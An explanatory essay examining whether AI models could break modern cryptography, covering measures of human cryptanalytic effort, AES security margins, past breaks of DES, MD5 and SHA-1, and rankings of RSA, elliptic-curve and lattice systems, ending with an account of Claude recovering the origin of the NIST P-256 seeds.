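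Birch, relaying a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a list of 376 AI mathematics papers that OpenAI had released. The post also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the big AI companies had quietly begun to test whether their internal models could break important protocols. Birch commented that anyone with such an ability would have little reason to announce it. He compared this to 1917, when British intelligence read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico, and made the leak appear to come from the Mexican telegraph company so that Germany would keep using the broken code.

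The gap in the list is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI may have found something and held it back, but it may also have tried and failed, not tried, or left the subject out as a precaution before knowing whether there was anything to hide. The wartime comparison doesn't fit very well either, because Britain wanted to keep reading German messages, whereas Anthropic had found a weakness in HAWK, told its designers and published it. The speculation lasted anyway, and America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracks the claims, traces the November rumours about RSA back to it.

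### Counting the hours

Green's study, *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), starts from the observation that every public-key scheme in use depends on a conjecture that some problem is hard, and that people rarely ask how much effort anyone has put into solving it. It covers the elliptic-curve problem, structured and plain lattices, and the decoding problem behind code-based cryptography, with factoring and a few others for comparison. Its data run up to 9 October, the date of the last post that Schneier linked to.

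The data come from the published literature. A search of four databases of research papers found roughly 16,000 candidates, which AI models classified against a written set of rules. A second pass rechecked the papers the models had included, the borderline ones and a sample of the rejects, leaving 2,877 items. A paper that deals with two problems counts as half a paper for each.

But a two-page note and ten years' work each count as one paper, so the study also estimates how much time each researcher spent on a problem, based on the share of their publications about it over a moving five-year window. A cryptographer with ten papers in the window, four of them on attacking lattices, adds 0.4 of a "research-allocation year" to the total for lattices each calendar year. To make these estimates, the models matched 7,613 authorships to about 3,240 people.

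On this measure, lattices have received about 1.7 times as much work as elliptic curves, though the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 depending on the counting method and databases. Lattices overtook elliptic curves in 2017 by number of papers and in 2019 by estimated research years. Factoring and the closely related discrete-logarithm problem on ordinary numbers together have still received the most work.

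The result conflicts slightly with what Green wrote in July, when he listed lattices among the areas too few people had examined. If effort were all that mattered, lattices would now be better tested than the elliptic curves that protect much of today's traffic. But the comparison calls for caution, partly because paper counts reflect progress more than effort. The best general attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve dates from the 1970s, and someone who spends a year failing to improve on it will probably publish nothing. Lattice attacks, by contrast, have improved in many small steps, each worth a paper. A low count for elliptic curves may therefore mean that few people looked, or that many looked and found nothing, which would support opposite conclusions about safety.

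The study also measures how far each system is from anything that people have actually computed. It estimates the work needed to break the system with known methods, divides this by the work in the largest public solution of the same kind of problem, and gives the answer in bits:

*g* = log₂ *W*(target) − log₂ *W*(largest public solve)

For P-256 the gap is 69 bits, so breaking it would take about 6 × 10^20 times as much work as the largest public computation. For 2,048-bit RSA the gap is roughly 35 bits, or a factor of 35 billion. According to the study, these figures should not be treated as security levels or compared too closely across families, because the operations and memory requirements differ. The lattice figures, for instance, cover a single call to the main subroutine, and a full attack on ML-KEM-512 would add about nine bits. Still, nobody will close the 69-bit gap for P-256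 by running the known attack on more machines, so AI would have to contribute a better attack.

Some of the errors in the totals are known. The study says in bold type that its estimates "may substantially overstate researcher time", since someone who publishes only on lattices may spend most of the week teaching. An alternative version scales the figures down by career stage, but the scaling is itself an assumption. Schneier wrote on 15 October that the study also leaves out academic work that never became a paper and everything that intelligence agencies have done in secret, which makes the totals too low. He called the study "a good first stab" at such a measure, which seems about right for a page labeled a working draft.

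Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, built the software, ran the analysis and wrote the page, with contributions from a third, GPT-6 Astra. Green set the questions, made the main decisions about method and oversaw the project. One of Schneier's readers complained that he therefore had no idea how accurate the work was, and said Green should explain what overseeing it meant. His request is reasonable, because the findings depend on the models having sorted 16,000 papers correctly. The headline ratio is probably more reliable than any individual total, since many sorting mistakes would affect both families.

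The study does not cover AES or any other symmetric cipher. Schneier reports that Green had become pessimistic about those too, but the study does not contain his reasons.

### From research years to an AI budget

The last part of the study converts research years into inference budgets, the cost of running AI models long enough to do the same amount of work. Any such figure depends on how productive one assumes the models to be. For a rough estimate, suppose that about $100,000, the cost of each attack Anthropic announced in July, buys the equivalent of one research year, and that each of the 3,240 people in the study gave ten full years to cryptanalysis. Ten years is a large exaggeration, since they average fewer than three papers each. Repeating all their work would then cost $3.2 billion, or $324 million at one year each, and governments and large technology companies can afford either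 amount.

Together with the July post, this suggests an argument. People trust a public-key system because others have tried to break it and failed. Those attempts add up to a limited amount of work, which one can roughly estimate. AI may soon be able to do more work than that affordably, and the human failures would then give people little reason to trust the system.

Green's starting point is sound, and it was the standard view long before AI. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) observed that cryptographers commonly credit AES-128, P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA with 128 bits of security, based on extensive cryptanalysis that "appears to have stabilized". In 2023, a participant on NIST's mailing list started the thread *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* to ask what would happen if AI learned to break ciphers. The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan replied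 that ChatGPT's chess was underwhelming, but he added that cryptographers design systems hoping that breaking them takes a certain minimum effort, and that they had misjudged that effort before because they didn't know about certain algorithms or tricks.

Designers also publish proofs of security, but these usually show that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving some underlying problem, and the hardness of that problem remains a conjecture. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger (2024) thinks this has made people complacent. In slides for a conference on post-quantum cryptography, she wrote that clean assumptions give clean proofs but "insulate users from mathematics". She quoted her colleague Emmanuel Thomé's worry that people come to regard an assumption as something they can store for good. She also saw "little market for cryptanalysis". Builders of new schemes far outnumber the people trying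 to solve factoring, and have better career prospects. This supports Green's suspicion that the total human effort on cryptanalysis is smaller than the importance of these systems would suggest.

It is less certain whether AI can exceed that effort with modest resources, because so far producing ideas has taken much less work than finding out which are right. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, built a system around this difference. Their agents propose large numbers of attacks, nearly all of them wrong, and the system discards everything that fails an exact test before a researcher looks at the rest. In August they reported that eight published constructions had failed. One was an electronic voting protocol in which a voter under pressure could no longer conceal their vote. All eight failures were in what designers had built on top of the hard problems,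 and the agents did not weaken the problems themselves. Olejnik and Naskrecki add that cryptanalysis has always rewarded one person who develops a single idea at length, and that their method does not replace this.

Models are getting better at the deeper kind of work too. Fluri and colleagues, in the abstract that Schneier reproduced in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, wrote that AI attacks "may soon match, and in places exceed" the published ones. Checking may remain slow for attacks too large to run, like the one on 7-round AES, but it is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who wants a key, because the attacker can test whether the key works.

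### Do hours measure the chance of a new idea?

The weakest part of the argument is the use of time as a measure of how likely somebody is to find a break. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating chances from a run of outcomes, shows how much this assumes. Treat each research year as an independent try with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose that nothing else is known about that chance. If *n* years have all failed, the probability that another *m* years will produce a break is

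*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The alarming reading of Green's study is that the odds of a break are about even if AI does as much work as people have done so far, and about 90 per cent if it does nine times as much.

The result changes if we assume that, before anybody started, there was an even chance that no feasible attack exists. After 1,000 years of failed effort, the probability that another 1,000 will succeed is then about one in 2,000, because a long run of failures is what one would expect if the problem really is hard. Both calculations use the same amount of human effort. The answer drops from one in two to one in 2,000 because of a belief about the mathematics, which no count of papers can supply. The formula is far too crude to give real odds for P-256, but a better formula would have the same difficulty. The study warns that nobody can turn publication counts into a security guarantee.

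Cryptographers read the same papers and learn the same methods, so their years of work are not independent attempts, and the thousandth year on a problem may add very little to the first hundred. Progress depends on someone bringing in a method that the others lacked. SIKE and the scheme it came from had been studied for more than a decade when two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in 2022, using a theorem that a number theorist had published in 1997. In her slides, Heninger similarly attributes breaks to "one-off tricks".

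Factoring shows how much one new idea could help cryptanalysts. With known methods, breaking a single 1,024-bit RSA key would take about a million processor-core-years, an estimate that Heninger credits to Thomé. The running time of those methods depends on an exponent of 1/3 in a standard formula. Heninger notes that a method that reduced the exponent to 1/4 could "take out" 2,048-bit keys. Nobody can say whether such a method exists or how many years of research it would take to find.

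Many copies of one model may have the same blind spots, so a billion dollars' worth of attempts could amount to a few attempts repeated many times. In the AIMer test, all six models missed the human attack's central method. But a model trained on most of published mathematics is unusually well placed to connect a cipher with a forgotten theorem from another field, and the HAWK attack came from combining known tools. The evidence up to October therefore supports the forecast that AI was likely to find attacks that people had missed but could have found with existing methods, not the broader forecast that it would break everything. Such missed attacks are most common where few specialists have worked.

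AI's failures are also evidence. Aumasson suggested that the most significant result of the July work on AES might be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack, and none at all against the full cipher. If strong models keep failing to break AES or P-256, confidence in both should rise, which is what Green hoped for in July. But outsiders can count only the failures that AI companies publish, and they would also need to know how hard the model tried. In the first runs on AES, it did not try very hard.

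## How far does a security margin protect symmetric ciphers?

Schneier's October note mentions over-engineering without arguing for it, but he had argued for it eight years earlier, when the worry was quantum computers. In *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018), he wrote that cryptographers choose longer keys than strictly necessary because they discover new tricks all the time. He put it more briefly on 30 November 2026: "We assume cryptanalytic breakthroughs when we design algorithms."

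Designers can strengthen a cipher with a longer key or more rounds. A longer key slows down an attacker who tries every key, and Schneier roughly estimates that each extra bit adds less than one per cent to the user's work. More rounds make it harder to find a shortcut. In differential cryptanalysis, the best-known kind of shortcut, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a pattern in how the results differ. If a pattern survives one round with a probability of 1 in 64, it survives two rounds about once in 4,096 tries and ten rounds about once in 2^60. Each extra round therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 64, while the user only has to compute one more round. AES does far better than this example, since its designers showed that no single trail of differences through four rounds has a probability above 2^-150, and there are only 2^128 possible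 blocks to try.

### What an 800-fold gain would do

At the upper estimate, the July attack on 7-round AES-128 is 800 times faster than the attack it improves on, a gain of about 9.6 bits. The published speed-up applies only to seven rounds, and nobody has found an 800-fold gain over trying every key of the full cipher. If somebody did, AES-128 would drop from 128 bits of security to about 118. At 10^18 keys a second, the search would then take about 10^10 years, roughly the age of the universe, instead of 10^13.

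It would take five such gains combined to bring the search down to 12 days. Whether five is a lot depends on how often they come. Nobody improved on the 2013 attack on 7 rounds for 13 years, but Claude Mythos Preview did so in about a week. However, such improvements don't necessarily accumulate. Most of July's gain came from removing a guess that the attacker previously had to make, which can only be done once.

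AES-128 also holds up better against quantum computers than one would expect from the usual rule that Grover's method halves the effective key length. Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that Grover's steps have to run one after another, so dividing the search among many machines wastes much of the advantage. Splitting the search among 65,536 ordinary processors gives each one 65,536 times less work, but splitting it among 65,536 quantum computers gives each one only 256 times less. On generous assumptions about the hardware, Valsorda calculates that finding one AES-128 key within ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running side by side. NIST, whose guidance he quotes, also considers 128-bit keys safe, provided that nobody finds a new weakness in AES. AI might find such a weakness, so these assurances apply only to attacks that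 search for the key.

### Schneier's aliens

In his 2018 essay, Schneier imagines aliens with enough mathematics to break all our encryption. He thinks public-key systems might be vulnerable to them because those systems are built on number theory. But he cannot imagine symmetric ciphers being defeated, because they are "so much nonlinear muddle" and so easy to make more complicated. He writes that a version of AES with a 512-bit block, a 512-bit key and 128 rounds would be secure until computers "are made of something other than matter", unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what we now understand. He quoted the passage again in November 2026 and said the point still stood.

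Nobody uses that cipher. It has almost 13 times as many rounds as AES-128 and would be slower by roughly the same factor, which many applications could tolerate in an emergency. The example is a good argument that defenders could always switch to a stronger symmetric cipher. Green similarly hoped in July that any AI able to make real progress against ciphers could also help strengthen them. But a replacement takes years to reach every device, and it cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The security of that traffic depends on the margin in the AES people actually use, which has 10 to 14 rounds.

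### How many rounds are enough?

Schneier used to think AES had too few. In May 2000, five months before NIST chose the cipher, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000), in *The Twofish Team’s Final Comments on AES Selection*, compared the finalists by a "safety factor". If a cipher has *n* rounds and *b* is the largest number of rounds that anyone has broken, the factor is

*σ* = *n* / *b*

A factor of 1 means the whole cipher is broken. The team gave Serpent 3.56 and its own Twofish 2.67. The 128-bit version of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, got only 1.11. The team was a competitor, and its rating of Rijndael was harsh, because the 9-round attack behind it applied only to the version with a 256-bit key. The team wanted a factor of at least 2, which by its count required 18 rounds for Rijndael.

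NIST chose Rijndael without changing its number of rounds. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) give three reasons in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*: people who wanted more rounds disagreed about how many, new versions would have needed new speed tests, and Rijndael's designers thought their margin was sufficient. Schneier argued for more rounds again in July 2009. In *Another New AES Attack*, he wrote that if you can break *n* rounds of a cipher, you should design it with 2*n* or 3*n*. He suggested 16 rounds for AES-128 and 28 for AES-256, and stood by this advice in *New Attack on AES* (2011). NIST did not follow it, and NIST (2023) updated the text of the standard after determining that no technical revisions were necessary.

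AES, the world's most widely used cipher, is not over-engineered in the way Schneier asked for. If we count the attacks on 7 rounds as the best serious ones, AES-128 has a safety factor of 1.43, and 16 rounds would have raised it to 2.29. By the strict definition of 2000, which counts any key recovery faster than trying every key, the factor has been 1 since the 2011 attack on the full cipher. Yet AES is plainly not broken in any way that matters to its users, so the safety factor is too crude to be much of a guide to practical security.

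Schneier's optimism in 2026 is more consistent with his earlier views than this suggests. In October 2000 he predicted that someone would find an academic attack on Rijndael within five years, but he did not believe anyone would ever find an attack that let someone read Rijndael-encrypted traffic. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) quotes this forecast and agrees with it, except for the five-year timeframe.

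Aumasson thinks designers are too cautious. They start with a high number of rounds because nobody wants their cipher broken during a competition, and standards bodies don't lower the number once years of analysis have shown that it is too high. He proposed cutting the rounds of AES, ChaCha, SHA-3 and BLAKE2. ChaCha is a symmetric cipher that many websites and apps use as an alternative to AES. SHA-3 and BLAKE2 are hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint and use repeated rounds much as ciphers do.

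| Algorithm | Standard rounds | Most rounds with a practical attack, late 2025 | Aumasson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 5 | 10 |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | none of note | 8 |

In *6 years after too much crypto* (2025), Aumasson reviewed his own four proposals and judged that all of them held up. Attacks on AES, SHA-3 and BLAKE2 had hardly improved. But the best attack on 7 rounds of ChaCha fell from 2^238 operations to 2^148 in six years, a loss of 90 bits, and he does not credit AI with the improvement. Aumasson dismisses the attack because it needs about 2^126 blocks of data. Nobody had published an attack on 8 rounds, but his 8-round version would be only one round beyond the attack that had just improved so much. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers that version too risky. The dispute does not affect users of the 20-round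 version.

Aumasson is also a little too relaxed about how much strength a cipher could lose. He imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations and an attacker with 10 billion processor cores, each testing 10 billion keys a second. In the January 2020 version of the paper, he writes that this attacker would need over twelve thousand years for even a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key. It would actually take about twelve thousand seconds, or a little over three hours. No such computer exists, and at 10^18 operations a second the full attack would take 40,000 years. Still, losing 28 bits of security would be serious, and Aumasson himself classifies a cipher in that position as "wounded".

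### Why Aumasson expects language models to fail

Three days after Anthropic announced its attacks in July, Aumasson wrote that he was confident language models would not break any of the established schemes. His main reason, which Green and Schneier also give, is that symmetric ciphers are a mess, but he explains what this means better than they do. Cipher designers try to remove every pattern that would let someone describe the computation more simply than by listing its steps. BLAKE3, a hash function Aumasson helped to design, is essentially a long series of additions, bit rotations and XORs (an XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ). Addition and XOR each disrupt regularities that the other preserves. We would expect the equations for the whole function to have a huge number of terms and no visible order, which would leave even a model that is good at mathematics with little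 structure to exploit.

Aumasson allows for exceptions, such as the hash function Poseidon, whose designers kept it algebraically simple because it has to work inside certain cryptographic proofs. If structure mattered most, AI should have done best against Poseidon. In Anthropic's July experiments, however, it made little progress there, and its largest gain was against LEA, a cipher built entirely from additions, rotations and XORs. It also made little progress against Salsa20, which uses the same operations. These preliminary results suggest that a lack of algebraic structure protects a cipher less than Aumasson thinks, and that earlier scrutiny counts for more.

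Another of his reasons is that people have spent thousands of hours studying the established designs, mostly without success, so most of that work is unpublished. He adds that the standard ways of using a cipher to encrypt long messages are themselves secure, so only the scrambling core is left to attack. In his view, nearly all attacks on that core are variants of differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored so thoroughly that a model is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack. The AES attack is consistent with this view, since it improved a known method and didn't get past 7 rounds.

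Aumasson's remaining reason is less convincing. Cryptanalysts often find a statistical bias by running experiments, without knowing its cause, and he thinks having to design and interpret such experiments makes the task harder for a model. That may be true, but an agent with a computer can run experiments continuously, and a model can check an attack for itself if the attack can be tested by experiment.

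### Attacks that nobody has thought of

A security margin measured against known attacks may give no protection against a new kind. Cryptographers knew this when they chose AES. Nechvatal and colleagues warned that counting broken rounds might be a poor guide to a cipher's resistance to "new and novel techniques". They declined to name a backup cipher partly because nobody could know which algorithms a future breakthrough would affect. Schneier and colleagues wrote that it is fairly easy to design a cipher that resists known attacks and much harder to design one that resists unknown ones. They listed four kinds of attack that researchers had published in the two years since the AES competition's entries came out.

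One of the four, the slide attack, is a particular problem for ciphers that rely on extra rounds for security. It works against ciphers whose rounds are all identical, however many there are, so a cipher with that flaw would be no safer with 128 rounds than with 10. AES avoids the problem by using different key material in every round. Its designers could do this because they understood the danger, but that does not guarantee that AES would resist a new attack of the same kind.

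MISTY1, a Japanese cipher with a 128-bit key that became an international standard, shows how quickly a security margin can disappear. Its designers had proofs that it resisted the two leading methods of attack, differential and linear cryptanalysis. In 2015 a new technique broke the full cipher, and later that year another researcher reduced the work to 2^70 operations, a loss of 58 bits within months. The attack left MISTY1 with no margin in rounds, but it is useless in practice because it requires the encryption of every one of the 2^64 possible message blocks under a single key.

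Attacks on AES-256, the longer-key version of AES, improved sharply between 2000 and 2009. In 2000 Schneier and six colleagues published an attack on 9 of its 14 rounds that took 2^224 operations. By 2009 other researchers had cut this to 2^39, which an ordinary computer can manage. They could also break 10 rounds in 2^45 operations and 11 in 2^70. These are related-key attacks, which work only if the victim encrypts data under several keys that are related in a specific way, and well-designed systems don't do that. The attacks exploit the way AES-256 derives the key for each round from the main key, which Schneier called "pretty lousy". AES-128 doesn't share this weakness, so he advised people building new applications to use it despite its shorter key.

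### How earlier algorithms failed

Past failures give some idea of how often new attacks exhaust a margin, and how much notice users get.

| Algorithm | Published | What failed | First clear public warning | First practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | key too short | 1977 | 1997 |
| MD5 | 1992 | new method for finding collisions | 1996 | 2004 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | new method for finding collisions | 2005 | 2017 |
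| AES-128 | 2001 | nothing in practice | 2011 (academic break) | none |

DES, the US standard before AES, had a 56-bit key, which critics said from the start was too short. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Volunteers pooling their computers found one in 1997, and the following year a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found one in 56 hours. DES had almost no margin in its key length, but its rounds resisted attack well. Differential cryptanalysis, which academics published around 1990, needed 2^47 chosen messages to break DES. IBM's designers, who had known about the method since 1974 and kept it secret, had built DES to resist it.

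DES's designers do not seem to have anticipated linear cryptanalysis, published in 1993. The attack reduced the 56-bit cipher's strength by about 13 bits, but it needs 2^43 blocks of known plaintext, or about 70 terabytes, all encrypted under one key. Trying every key was still the easier way to read someone's messages, so DES is a small success for over-engineering.

The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 did worse. A hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, a pair of files with the same fingerprint. MD5's 128-bit fingerprints give only 64 bits of security against this, because a plain search needs about the square root of the number of possible fingerprints. In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found collisions in MD5's core, but under conditions that didn't quite match the real function. Eight years later a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced real collisions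 in about an hour. Many systems went on using MD5, and Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a collision to pass as genuine Microsoft software. Aumasson lists Flame among the very few cases in which cryptanalysis of a modern symmetric algorithm has compromised a real system.

SHA-1 took longer to break. In 2005, Wang's team announced an attack that reduced its security well below the intended 80 bits, but nobody produced a collision until 2017. Aumasson points out that the successful attack refined the 2005 one and took about as much computation as people had estimated then. Users who took the first announcement seriously had 12 years to move. Even MD5 is not broken in every respect, since it is still infeasible to find a file that matches a fingerprint somebody else has chosen.

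These are poor precedents for AES in one way. A hash function has no secret key, so an attacker can do all the work privately and choose both files. Someone attacking a cipher usually also needs data from the victim, and that requirement often makes the attack impossible. AES has also held up very well. The first good attack on 6 rounds, in 2000, took 2^44 operations, and 25 years later 6 rounds is still the most anyone can break in practice.

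The warning periods in the table lasted between 8 and 20 years because people published partial results as they found them. AI may shorten these periods. With the LEA result, a 13-round version went from far out of reach to breakable on a desktop in one step, and a company could make several such steps before announcing any of them. If 8 or 9 rounds of AES became breakable in the same way, the standard would have very little security margin left.

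### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that AES, ChaCha or any other practical symmetric cipher is secure. A 2025 paper that Aumasson cites proved that 8-round AES behaves close to ideally in how differences between inputs carry through to outputs, which is evidence of resistance to only one family of attacks. The standard ways of encrypting long messages also have security proofs, but these assume that the underlying cipher is sound. Public-key designers can tie their schemes to a well-known mathematical problem, whereas the designer of a symmetric cipher usually has only the record of failed attacks. In 2000, Schneier and colleagues described the state of the art as being unable to break an algorithm and knowing that "all those other smart people can't either".

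A proof that P does not equal NP would not change this. P versus NP concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, and AES-128 has one fixed size. The cipher could have a shortcut even if hard problems exist in general. A proof that P equals NP would imply that fast methods exist for a huge range of problems, but it might not provide one that anybody could run against a 128-bit key.

The one-time pad does have an unconditional proof of security. It combines each message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, and no amount of mathematics or computing power can recover the text without the key. It was Schneier's last resort against the aliens, but he thinks it is unusable outside a few specialised niches, because the two sides must first safely exchange as much key material as the total length of the messages they will ever send.

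## Why are public-key systems thought to be easier targets?

Schneier gave his fullest public account of AI cryptanalysis on 30 November 2026, while rumours of a breakthrough at the AI companies were spreading. He wrote that he had no inside knowledge, but he thinks public-key systems are more vulnerable than symmetric ciphers and hash functions. Among public-key systems, he considers lattices the easiest targets and 1970s systems such as RSA the hardest, with elliptic curves "somewhere in the middle". He also thought the membership of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which experts had just formed to assess AI results, implied that the group expected results on public-key systems.

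Schneier thinks public-key systems are easier targets because they contain more mathematics for an attacker to work with. His concern about lattices is that they have had fewer years of study.

### Mathematics and muddle

The point about mathematics comes from Ian Cassels, a British mathematician who worked as a cryptanalyst at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later wrote well-known textbooks on elliptic curves and the geometry of lattices. Cassels called cryptography a mixture of mathematics and muddle, and warned that "without the muddle the mathematics can be used against you". Schneier argues that public-key cryptography has "a much higher math-to-muddle ratio", which makes it an easier target for superhuman mathematicians.

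Designers can't strengthen a public-key system just by adding more scrambling steps, as they can with a symmetric cipher. In a symmetric cipher, almost any scrambling step will do, provided that someone with the key can undo it. In public-key encryption, a stranger scrambles the message with one key and the owner unscrambles it with another, so an exact mathematical relation has to connect the two keys, and the attacker can see one of them. Extra rounds don't help either. RSA, for example, encrypts by raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after a division. Doing this twice with the same modulus (the number one divides by) is the same as doing it once with a different power, so a second round would add no security.

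Attacking a public-key system also requires less help from the victim. The July attack on 7-round AES requires 2^105 chosen messages, which alone makes it impossible. Someone attacking an RSA key needs only the public key, so they can work in private for years and check any answer with a single multiplication.

The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July, for example, depended on a symmetry in the scheme's lattice. But not every public-key system has so much mathematical structure. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's 2024 standards, builds digital signatures entirely out of hash functions, so an attacker has little more structure to exploit than in the hash function itself. The disadvantage is that its signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions alone.

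### The problem behind each family

Schneier groups RSA with Diffie–Hellman, the original method for agreeing on a key, published in 1976. Diffie–Hellman relies on the difficulty of the discrete-logarithm problem. For example, dividing successive powers of 3 by 17 leaves remainders of 3, 9, 10, 13 and so on. Anyone given the remainder 13 can quickly work out that it came from the fourth power. If the divisor is a 600-digit number instead of 17, nobody knows how to find the power in a reasonable time.

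Factoring and this older discrete-logarithm problem share a weakness because whole numbers break up into primes. Numbers with only small prime factors are fairly common, and the best attacks collect huge quantities of them and combine the information from them. This is why a 2,048-bit RSA key provides only about 112 bits of security.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same kind of problem with points on a curve. Two points can be added to get a third, but nobody has published a useful equivalent of small primes for well-chosen curves. The best general attack in the open literature uses only the rule for adding points. It takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points, or 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve. In the 1990s mathematicians found faster attacks on two special kinds of curve by using their extra structure, and the standard curves avoid both kinds.

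The lattice problem behind ML-KEM looks like school algebra. Its middle size has 768 equations in 768 unknowns, which a computer could solve almost instantly if the equations were exact. But each equation is off by a small random amount, and the usual method of solving them magnifies these errors until the answer is useless. Finding the true solution amounts to finding a grid point near a given spot. In a structured lattice, many of the equations are rearranged copies of others, and this repetition might help an attacker.

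### Why longer keys help less

Schneier's rough estimate in June was that doubling a key's length at most doubles the defender's work. This is about right for AES but too optimistic for RSA. The table uses NIST's standard equivalents, which reflect the best published attacks.

| Bits of security | AES key | Elliptic-curve key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | – | 224 | 2,048 |
| 128 | 128 | 256 | 3,072 |
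| 192 | 192 | 384 | 7,680 |
| 256 | 256 | 512 | 15,360 |

With ordinary multiplication, the work of using a private key grows with roughly the cube of its length. Going from 128 to 256 bits of security therefore multiplies an elliptic-curve user's work by about 8 and an RSA user's by about 125, compared with 1.4 for AES. Longer keys are still worthwhile because the attacker's work grows far more. But RSA users do more work for each extra bit of security because factoring has already become easier than trying every possibility.

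RSA's early history shows how much attacks on a public-key system can improve. In 1977 its inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit key, and one of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994 after eight months of work, helped by faster computers and better methods. RSA survived because its users could move to longer keys.

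Users could not keep lengthening their keys indefinitely if somebody found a much better factoring method. Suppose that factoring an *n*-bit number took only *n*^6 steps, an invented figure. At 10^18 steps a second, a 2,048-bit key would last 74 seconds. Doubling its length would multiply the attacker's work by 64 and the user's by 8, so the key would last about 79 minutes. Reaching 128 bits of security would require a key of 2.6 million bits, and an operation that takes a millisecond with a 2,048-bit key would take 25 days.

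### Two ways to rank the systems

RSA, elliptic curves and lattices are all highly mathematical, so how mathematical they are does not help much in ranking them. Schneier instead ranks them by how long people have studied them. He calls the security of lattices "still a relatively new field of study", unlike factoring and the discrete-logarithm problem.

The dates support him. Diffie–Hellman and RSA date from 1976 and 1977, elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985 and lattice cryptography from about 1996, while researchers introduced the kind of structured problem behind ML-KEM only around 2010. Factoring is much older. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin says people have studied it for about 350 years. But they had little practical reason to factor large numbers before 1977 and no computers for most of that time, so the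 figure overstates how much testing RSA has had.

John D. Cook, a mathematician and data-privacy consultant, considered the same question two days before Schneier and quoted the same remark by Cassels. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) sorts the systems into two groups but doesn't rank them, though people have treated his post as a ranking. AES and the hash function SHA-256 are mostly muddle, and few people expect a mathematical discovery to threaten them. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices have a lot of structure that a discovery might exploit. Cook notes that people believe lattices can resist quantum computers, but he doesn't see why they should be immune to new mathematics.

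Cook, Schneier, Green and Aumasson all think symmetric systems are safer. Of the four, only Schneier ranks the public-key families, and his ranking is easier to dispute. If the amount of research matters more than the number of years, Green's estimates of research effort would make elliptic curves more exposed than lattices, because lattices have received more work. Factoring is the least exposed by either measure. Others have ranked the systems differently. Bryan, the philosopher who worried in October about the collapse of public-key encryption, illustrated the danger with RSA, which Schneier considers one of the least exposed systems. Bellovin recalls that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which were more efficient and, he writes, "might even have been more secure".

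Schneier applied his reasoning again on 3 December, the day after the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. The instruction surprised him because he regards all of those algorithms as relatively new and therefore more vulnerable to AI. He exaggerates slightly, since the code-based system McEliece dates from 1978 and the basic idea of hash-based signatures from the 1970s. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards most people will use, are as new as he suggests.

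### The origin of the NIST curves

Elliptic curves had also been under suspicion for a reason unrelated to years of study. The curves that NIST published in 2000, including P-256, have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where "mod *p*" means keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime *p*. The NSA supplied a seed for each curve, an unexplained string of 160 bits, and anyone could confirm that hashing the seed led to the published *b*. Because nobody can steer the output of a good hash function, the NSA could not have chosen *b* directly. But it could have tried one seed after another until it hit a curve with a weakness known only to itself. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that people had grounds for suspicion, since the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

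According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke like "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgot the wording. Solinas died in early 2023. That year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original phrases, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published on 16 October, reports that the seeds came from the computer's clock, not from phrases. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how an internal research version of Claude worked this out. Earlier attempts had tried to find the joke. Claude instead guessed that the program had used an ordinary random-number generator from the 1990s, and tested whether the seeds looked like its output. It then ran the generator backwards to find the starting values,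 which were times between May 1997 and April 1998. P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in a run started on 16 August 1997.

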